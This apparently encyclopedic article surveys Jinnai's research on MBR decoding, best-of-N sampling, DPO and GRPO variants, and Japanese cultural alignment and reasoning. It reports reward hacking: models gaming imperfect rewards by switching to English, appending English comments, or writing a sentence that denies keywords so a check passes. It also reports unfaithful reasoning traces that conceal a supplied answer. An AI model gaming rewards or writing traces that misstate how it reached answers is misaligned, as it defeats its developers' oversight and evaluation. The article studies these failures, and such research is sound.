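The proof assumes that the utility lies between 0 and 1 and that similar reference texts give similar utilities. It also assumes that the utility is the inner product of two embeddings, which are lists of d numbers that represent the texts, where d is at least 4. Some of the best measures of translation quality, such as COMET, are not inner products.

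The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. Drawing more samples does not remove the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the model's texts are from human ones. Ohashi, Honda and colleagues, including Jinnai, found evidence for this dependence in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding* (2024), where MBR decoding's performance varied with how closely the samples matched the true distribution of reference texts.

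However, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything at the sample sizes people use. For an embedding of 768 numbers, a common size, and 128 samples, the part that contains d is already about 20, while regret can never exceed 1. The theorem only describes a trend for large n.

### Speech and long documents

MBR decoding has since returned to speech recognition. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025), a single-author paper, compared it with beam search on several models, including OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper. On clear English recordings, the large Whisper model got about 3.6% of words wrong with beam search, 3.1% with MBR decoding from four samples and 2.9% with 64. When noise was as loud as the speech, the error rate was about 8% with beam search and 5.7% with MBR decoding.

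On noisy recordings of meetings, though, it rose from 38% to 57%. Jinnai also warns that the most typical output of a biased model has the same bias. If a model tends to write sentences that are too short, MBR decoding will choose a short one. Because the method needs extra computing, it is better suited to transcribing recordings than to live captions.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is difficult to apply to long documents because most utility functions compare single sentences. Jinnai's *Document-Level Text Generation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance to combine sentence scores into a score for a pair of documents. This method did better than standard MBR decoding on document translation, text simplification and detailed image captions. Researchers are still extending MBR decoding, as in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*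 (2026).

### Best-of-N sampling and reward hacking

A typical answer is not always a good one. Best-of-N sampling (BoN) also draws N responses, but it returns the one with the highest score from a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to stand in for human judgement:

y_BoN = the y that maximises R(x, y)

where x is the prompt and R the reward model. The language model needs no retraining, so the method works even on models that a user can only query from outside. If preferences change, only the reward model has to change.

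Best-of-N sampling is vulnerable to reward hacking, which means scoring higher on an imperfect reward while doing worse at what was wanted. Each score combines a response's real quality with some error. The more responses there are, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen because of a large error in its favour. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues cite a test by Yann Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Best-of-N got worse in that test once N, the number of responses, passed 16. In Jinnai and colleagues' own test, with a reward model trained on little data, it got worse once N passed 32.

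Drawing fewer responses reduces the problem but also the benefit. Methods that train a language model against a reward usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The 2024 paper looks for a similar penalty that works at decoding time.

### MBR-BoN

The paper's method, MBR-BoN (RBoN_WD in earlier versions), adds the MBR score to the reward:

y = the y that maximises R(x, y) + β · (1/N) Σ U(y, y′)

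U is the similarity of two responses, measured here by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The number β, chosen in advance, sets the weight given to typicality. At β = 0 the method is ordinary best-of-N. As β grows without limit, the reward stops mattering and the method becomes MBR decoding.

Suppose a model produces responses A, B and C, and A has the highest reward. B and C are much alike, with a similarity of 0.8, but A resembles neither, with a similarity of 0.2 to B and 0.1 to C. Each response has a similarity of 1 with itself.

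| Response | Reward | MBR score | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | (1 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.43 | 1.22 | 1.43 |
| B | 0.8 | (0.2 + 1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| C | 0.6 | (0.1 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.23 |

The method chooses A when β is below 0.2/0.233, or about 0.86, and B when β is above that. It never chooses C, because B has a higher reward and is more typical. The method assumes that A's high reward is more likely to be an error than B's. If A is an unusually good answer, a large β makes the method reject it.

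Proposition 1 in the paper links the MBR score to the Wasserstein distance. A policy that always returns y puts all its probability on one text. The only way to turn it into the distribution of the N samples is to move 1/N of the probability from y to each sample. The total cost is (1/N) Σ C(y, y′), where C is the cost of moving probability between two texts. If C is −U, this is the MBR score with the sign reversed, so the text with the highest MBR score gives the policy closest to the model's own samples.

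Training methods normally use KL divergence for this purpose. For a policy that always returns y, KL divergence equals −log P(y), so it penalises any text with a low probability, whatever the text means. It treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different outputs, whereas the Wasserstein distance treats them as similar. KL values also vary widely, and for one prompt about Broadway actors they ranged from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses.

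The MBR score also fell with a response's distance from the centre of the sample, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.85, while log probability had almost no relation to that distance. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the MBR score and the centre were both calculated from the same embeddings. The better evidence is that best-of-N with a KL penalty barely improved on ordinary best-of-N.

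### The 2025 experiments

The paper appeared at the NAACL conference in 2025. Its experiments used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's hh-rlhf data. Two language models, Mistral 7B and Dolly 3B, each produced up to 128 responses per prompt. Three reward models of modest quality (SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST) were used to choose among these responses, and a stronger one, Eurus, was the reference. On AlpacaFarm, the three models' rankings correlated with Eurus's at only 0.32 to 0.40.

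MBR-BoN got higher reference scores than both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings. The reward model used to choose responses gave it lower scores than best-of-N, as one would expect if MBR-BoN gave up some misleading reward. MBR-BoN had little or no advantage when that model's scores agreed closely with the reference scores. Its comparisons added only about 2 seconds to the 134 seconds needed to generate 128 responses.

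Another experiment used the chosen responses as training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The preferred response came from either MBR-BoN or best-of-N, and the rejected one was the response with the lowest reward. Averaged over three runs, models trained on MBR-BoN's choices scored higher with Eurus than those trained on best-of-N's, and the overall result was the same with GPT-4o as judge.

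The largest limitation is that these tests use a reward model as the "true" objective. The results show that MBR-BoN helps responses chosen with a weak reward model score higher on a stronger one, but no human evaluation confirms that people would prefer those responses. The language models date from 2023 and are small by current standards.

Users also have to tune β. The chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 20, perhaps partly because reward models score on different scales. Jinnai and colleagues found that about ten example prompts were enough for tuning, but they used the reference score to choose β. A user without a trusted reference would need human judgements for those examples.

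### A second look by the same group

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) counted how often Eurus scored each method's response above the best-of-N response, with ties counted as half a win. It added two reward models, including the much better RM-Mistral-7B, and a simple alternative that replaces the MBR score with a penalty on short responses. This alternative maximises R(x, y) − β/|y|, where |y| is the response's length.

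The table shows percentage win rates against best-of-N for selected settings, ordered by how well the reward model's rankings correlate with the reference.

| Prompts and reward model | Correlation | Random response | MBR | MBR-BoN | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 54.8 |
| Harmlessness, SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 57.1 | 54.2 |
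| AlpacaFarm, SHP-Large | 0.29 | 30.3 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, OASST | 0.39 | 20.5 | 36.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| Helpfulness, OASST | 0.39 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 52.7 |
| Helpfulness, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 49.9 | 50.2 |

These figures are much less favourable to MBR-BoN than the NAACL paper's results. On AlpacaFarm, it won between 49.0% and 50.7% of the time with all five reward models, which is about even. Its highest win rate, 62.2%, came with a reward model so poor that even a random response beat best-of-N. With RM-Mistral-7B, the win rate was 49.9% on all three sets of prompts. The papers' results may differ partly because they use different measures. A method that avoids a few terrible responses can raise the average score without winning more often, and ties, which occur when two methods pick the same response, pull the win rate towards 50%.

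The length penalty needs no comparisons between responses, yet it did about as well as MBR-BoN overall. Some of the benefit of these methods may therefore come from avoiding short answers.

The same paper gives a theoretical reason why a penalty could help. If the method may choose at random among the responses, maximising reward minus β times the Wasserstein distance is equivalent to maximising reward in the worst case, where an adversary alters the rewards but must alter those of similar responses by similar amounts. This result does not strictly apply to MBR-BoN, which always returns a single response. It does apply to the random version, but that version won only 49.5% to 51.2% of the time. Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether real reward models make similar errors on similar responses.

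Other researchers have tried to improve the reward instead, for example by combining several reward models so that their errors partly cancel out. Jinnai and colleagues note that MBR-BoN works with any reward model, so a user could apply both.

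## Preference training, Japanese-language models and public views (2024–2026)

MBR-BoN changes which response a user sees without changing the language model. Jinnai and colleagues at CyberAgent have also worked on training the model itself, mostly on the data and rewards used.

### Filtering the pairs for DPO

For a prompt x with a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r, direct preference optimization (DPO) maximises the average of

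log σ( β log [π(y_c|x) / π₀(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x) / π₀(y_r|x)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, β is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In effect, DPO tries to make y_c more probable than it was and y_r less probable. But "preferred" only means better than the other response. If both are poor, DPO still pushes up the probability of y_c, and since the probabilities of all texts add up to 1, better texts lose out.

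Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), with Jinnai as third author, add a data filter in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*. They first train a reward model on the same pairs. Before each pass through the data, the language model writes a response to every prompt, and they permanently remove any pair where the reward model scores that response above the chosen response, y_c. The filter therefore gets stricter as the language model improves. Errors in the reward model should do less harm than in best-of-N sampling, because the reward model is used only to remove data, not as the objective.

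In one test, half of the preferred responses were the best of 16 and the other half were the better of two. Filtered DPO on this mixture did about as well as ordinary DPO on best-of-16 data alone. Another test simulated a project that has good responses for only a quarter of its data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model's win rate against the starting model on helpfulness prompts was 54.3% after ordinary DPO and 62.8% after filtered DPO. On harmlessness prompts, the rates were 89.1% and 94.4%. The largest model in these tests had only 2.8 billion parameters. Filtered DPO also needs a separate reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

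### Fewer human judgements

Human judgements are the expensive part of preference data. A known strategy called West-of-N draws N responses to each prompt, has annotators score all of them, and trains on the best and the worst. That takes N judgements per prompt. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, still draw N responses but send only k of them to the annotators, usually two. They pick the set Y of k responses that maximises

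(sum of the MBR scores in Y) + λ · d(Y)

Here the MBR score leaves out a response's similarity to itself. The second term, d(Y), increases as the chosen responses become less similar to each other. For two responses, it equals the negative of their similarity.

In the MBR-BoN example, the similarity was 0.8 between responses B and C, 0.2 between A and B, and 0.1 between A and C. With λ = 0, the method picks B and C, which are nearly the same, so the model learns little from a judgement between them. With any λ above 1/3, it picks A and C, the least similar pair.

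Jinnai and Honda trained Mistral 7B with DPO on a budget of two judgements per prompt, then used the reward model Eurus to compare the results with the starting model. Random pairs gave a win rate of about 57%, and West-of-N with four responses, on half as many prompts, gave 58.2%. The new method gave 60.3% with λ = 1 but only 55.3% with λ = 0, so the gain depends on the diversity term. Its advantage over West-of-N was much smaller when PairRM was the judge, at 57.0% against 56.6%. On the helpfulness prompts, West-of-N with eight responses worked well despite using far fewer prompts. Scoring all 128 responses for every prompt reached 67.3% but required 64 times as many judgements. A reward model stood in for human annotators throughout, so it is still unknown how much annotation the method would save with real people. The published abstract (2025) describes the chosen responses as diverse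 and "representative", where the preprint had "high-quality".

### Several rewards at once

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses a reward model directly. For each prompt the language model writes a group of responses, and each response gets an "advantage":

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If there are several rewards, GRPO adds them up before computing the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward with the larger standard deviation can then dominate training. When the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and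 5, the standard deviation of their total is √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no effect on training.

To fix this, they compute an advantage for each reward separately and add the results. With K uncorrelated rewards, each reward then has a correlation of 1/√K with the total, or 0.71 for two rewards. Changing a reward's scale, say from 0–1 to 0–100, no longer makes a difference.

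They tried both methods on translation from English into easy Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a measure of accuracy, and the other was a readability score that falls when a text contains difficult Japanese words. Readability varied more, and GRPO raised it while making the translations less accurate. A version of Llama 3.2 trained this way eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it answered in English and scored 0.99 for readability because the answer contained no difficult Japanese words.

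Over the whole test set, GRPO raised Llama's readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the GRPO model to the untrained one only 35.6% of the time, and the MO-GRPO model 68.8%. With Qwen 2.5, MO-GRPO won 88.8% of comparisons although its two rewards had hardly changed, so the judge was favoring something the rewards did not measure. Users do not always want the rewards to have equal influence, because a reward that barely varies may be mostly noise, and dividing by its small standard deviation amplifies that noise.

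A companion method changes the weights during training according to the model's progress on each objective. In *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, Ichihara and Jinnai (2025) applied it to advertising copy, which has to be good, varied and within a character limit. Overall scores rose and the model broke the limits less often. MO-GRPO also seems to have had some practical use, as the page for CyberAgent's *CAT-Translate-3.3b*, an openly licensed Japanese–English translation model that Jinnai uploaded, links to the MO-GRPO paper.

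### Preferences from another culture

Most preference data come from English speakers, and developers often translate the data to train models for other languages. In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) tested whether this keeps models from reflecting the moral views of Japanese users. The paper won the best paper award at a workshop on cross-cultural language processing.

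The test used two collections of short sentences about conduct, each labelled as morally wrong or not. JCommonsenseMorality (JCM) comes from crowd workers in Japan, and the comparable part of ETHICS comes from people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Jinnai machine-translated each collection into the other's language to separate the effect of language from that of culture. He then trained three Japanese language models on 14,000 entries from each version using DPO, with the right answer as the preferred response. The table shows their accuracy on JCM's Japanese test questions.

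| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the prompt) | 0.556 | 0.429 | 0.568 |
| JCM, Japanese | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.781 |
| JCM, translated into English | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.763 |
| ETHICS, translated into Japanese | 0.491 | 0.632 | 0.755 |
| ETHICS, English | 0.534 | 0.670 | 0.708 |

Training on Japanese judgements in English helped all three models more than training on foreign judgements in Japanese. Jinnai takes this as a sign that cultural differences may be harder for a model to bridge than language differences. But the evidence is uneven, with a gap of 19 points for CALM2 and less than one for Swallow. The pattern did not repeat on the ETHICS test questions, where Swallow did best after training on JCM and llm-jp stayed below 0.41 throughout, which is worse than chance. The JCM training and test sentences also come from the same collection,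 so they share more than a culture. Jinnai mentions that the two collections recruited their workers on different platforms, which could explain part of the result.

A second experiment came closer to normal practice. Jinnai translated real users' English prompts into Japanese, had CALM2 write two responses to each, and let a reward model pick the better one. Only about 0.4% of that reward model's training messages were Japanese. After DPO on these pairs, CALM2's accuracy on JCM rose from 0.556 to 0.721, still short of the 0.784 it reached with JCM itself. Its accuracy on ETHICS fell from 0.754 to 0.612. (According to the paper's conclusion both scores rose, but its table and discussion have the fall, which Jinnai puts down to weaker English after training on Japanese text.)

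Training on preferences from abroad improved CALM2's alignment with Japanese morality on this measure, though it was the only model tested. Some of the improvement may just be better instruction following, as CALM2 initially scored close to chance. One of Jinnai's examples suggests a remaining gap. JCM labels the sentence "I'm addicted to gambling" as wrong. The model trained on JCM gave the same label, while the one trained on translated prompts answered that it could not tell without more information.

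In *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025) wrote 809 four-option questions about yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folktales, and tested 31 models on them. Models trained on Japanese text did better than those trained mainly on English. Models trained first on mostly other languages and then further on Japanese did especially well, particularly those built on Llama 3.

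### Reasoning in Japanese

Many recent models write out a "reasoning trace" before they answer, usually in English. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters, CAT-Thinking, to write its trace in Japanese. The starting point was Swallow, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B with extra training on Japanese text. Training had three stages:

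1. Supervised learning on maths and coding traces that another model had translated into Japanese. Jinnai stopped this early so that the model could develop its own style.
2. GRPO with a generous reward, which gave partial credit for the right format, for a Japanese trace and for a correct answer.
3. GRPO with a strict reward, which required both an exact answer format and a correct answer.

The formula for the advantage explains why the first two stages were necessary. If every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Without the supervised stage this happened in 58% of batches on average, even with the generous reward, and with it in fewer than 7%. The extra Japanese text mattered too. The original Qwen model, given the same treatment, still wrote Japanese in only 6 of 192 traces after 15,000 steps. CAT-Thinking wrote Japanese in all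 of its traces, even when the question was in English. (The test counted a trace as Japanese if it contained one character of the hiragana script, but the published samples are Japanese throughout.)

At best, CAT-Thinking matched the strong English-reasoning baselines on several benchmarks. It fell behind on the Japanese versions of two science and maths tests, which is odd for a model that reasons in Japanese. Jinnai suspects the training tasks, most of which were in English. Nor did it do well on questions about Japanese culture:

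| Test | CAT-Thinking | Swallow | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCM | 86.7 | 88.3 | 70.8 |
| ETHICS, translated into Japanese | 72.2 | 75.9 | 72.9 |
| Jubaku (cultural bias) | 85.8 | 97.9 | 92.9 |

It scored below Swallow on all three and beat Qwen only on JCM. Because performance also suffered on the translated American and British questions, Jinnai thinks heavy training on maths and code damaged social judgement in general. He recommends including cultural and safety data in such training.

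Training also led CAT-Thinking to begin 85% of its traces with a question about whether it is permitted to solve the problem. According to Jinnai, the generous reward required traces of at least ten tokens, and this question was an easy way to reach the minimum.

Jinnai concludes that reasoning in Japanese is not yet worthwhile on capability alone. The case for it is that reasoning traces help users and developers understand a model, find its faults and check its safety, and Japanese speakers could read and audit Japanese traces directly. Qi, Chen and colleagues make the same point about oversight in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, and they too found that controlling the language of reasoning lowers accuracy.

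This argument only works if the trace reflects how the model reached its answer, and Jinnai cautions that it does not. The paper's appendix gives an example. To produce training data for CAT-Paws, a sister model that uses software tools, Jinnai gave the model the correct answer in its instructions. The model then wrote traces that appeared to work the answer out, without mentioning that the answer had been provided. Jinnai calls such unfaithful reasoning a problem for deployed systems, but used about 5,000 of these examples to train CAT-Paws, so a Japanese reader auditing that model would see traces in a style partly learned from unfaithful ones.

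### Books and lectures

Jinnai has also written or translated three textbooks for Japanese readers. The first, published in 2018, is a translation of Pat Morin's introductory *Open Data Structures*, and the manuscript is free online. The second, published in 2022, is a joint translation of the second edition of *Reinforcement Learning* by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the standard textbook on the subject. Jinnai advises anyone specialising in reinforcement learning to read the English original as well. The third is the 2025 textbook on heuristic search, which includes working Python code. Jinnai wrote it because there was no book on the subject in Japanese.

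In July 2025 Jinnai gave a two-part lecture on reinforcement learning for language models to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The first part explains training as narrowing down a set of texts. Pretraining selects natural Japanese from all possible strings of characters, and later training selects the texts that are also desirable. For example, "Cats are cute" and "Cats are not cute" are both natural replies to a cat lover, but only the first is desirable. Jinnai says that finding the desirable texts is reinforcement learning by definition, and that this is why the method works so well. However, it can hardly teach a model to produce text that the model never produces already, so Jinnai recommends further pretraining in that case. A year later, the original Qwen model failed to learn Japanese reasoning, which fits this warning.

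The second part is practical advice for university labs:

- Start with supervised learning and then try DPO, the easiest method to use.
- If a reward model is available, use GRPO, which in Jinnai's experience is fairly stable.
- Avoid proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method. Matching OpenAI's results with it takes at least 37 refinements that the papers leave out.
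- Be sceptical of papers that claim to beat DPO, because many tune their settings on the test data. On a small scale, DPO with better data solves most problems.
- Read the model's outputs one by one. Public benchmarks are only a rough guide.

Jinnai also described two cases of reward hacking from the group's own training runs with Sarashina, a small Japanese model. In the first, the model was learning to translate English headlines into Japanese and began to add an English comment after each translation. The reward model's designers had not expected English in a Japanese translation, and adding it raised the score. In the second, the task was to summarise a text using the keywords "library", "bird" and "autumn leaves". The reward checked only that these words appeared, and the model wrote that the text was not about libraries, birds or autumn leaves before summarising an article about a railway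 line. Jinnai's remedy is to train less and to penalise the model for diverging far from its starting version.

In both of Jinnai's cases, the model had done exactly what it was rewarded for. Jinnai then recommended an article by the researcher Ryoma Sato, summing up its subject as pitiable AIs that people trick into working hard towards the wrong goal, then call liars after revealing the real one. The slide reads, "When you do reinforcement learning, put yourself in the LLM's place."

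In a lecture in Nagoya the same year, Jinnai argued that even a language model that captured the distribution of human text exactly would not settle what to output. A prompt does not fully express what its writer wants, and a model cannot observe that intention, so better rewards alone would not solve the problem. A friend of Jinnai's who reads "our little one is so cute" knows that it refers to a cat, while a translation program writes "my child". The best answer to "Which Japanese city is the most pleasant to live in?" also depends on who is asking, and someone tired of the heat may want to hear Sapporo. A model therefore has to estimate the intention and choose the output with the highest expected usefulness, which is the idea behind MBR decoding. The example does not consider that the model could ask the user what they want.

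At the end of the July lecture, Jinnai announced CAT-RM, a set of Japanese reward models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. On a benchmark, they agreed with human ratings about 66.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for GPT-4o and 77.1% for CyberAgent's larger calm3. Jinnai expected to release them that month, but there is no sign of a release. In mid-2026, CyberAgent's page for *CAT-Thinking* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed collections for reasoning and translation models but none for CAT-RM.

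On a slide about whether academic researchers can beat the big technology companies, Jinnai wrote, as a personal view, that it is extremely optimistic to expect technical progress to solve society's problems automatically. Jinnai added that anyone who aims to solve those problems has no competitors. In these lectures and papers, Jinnai does not comment on catastrophic risk, regulation or governance.
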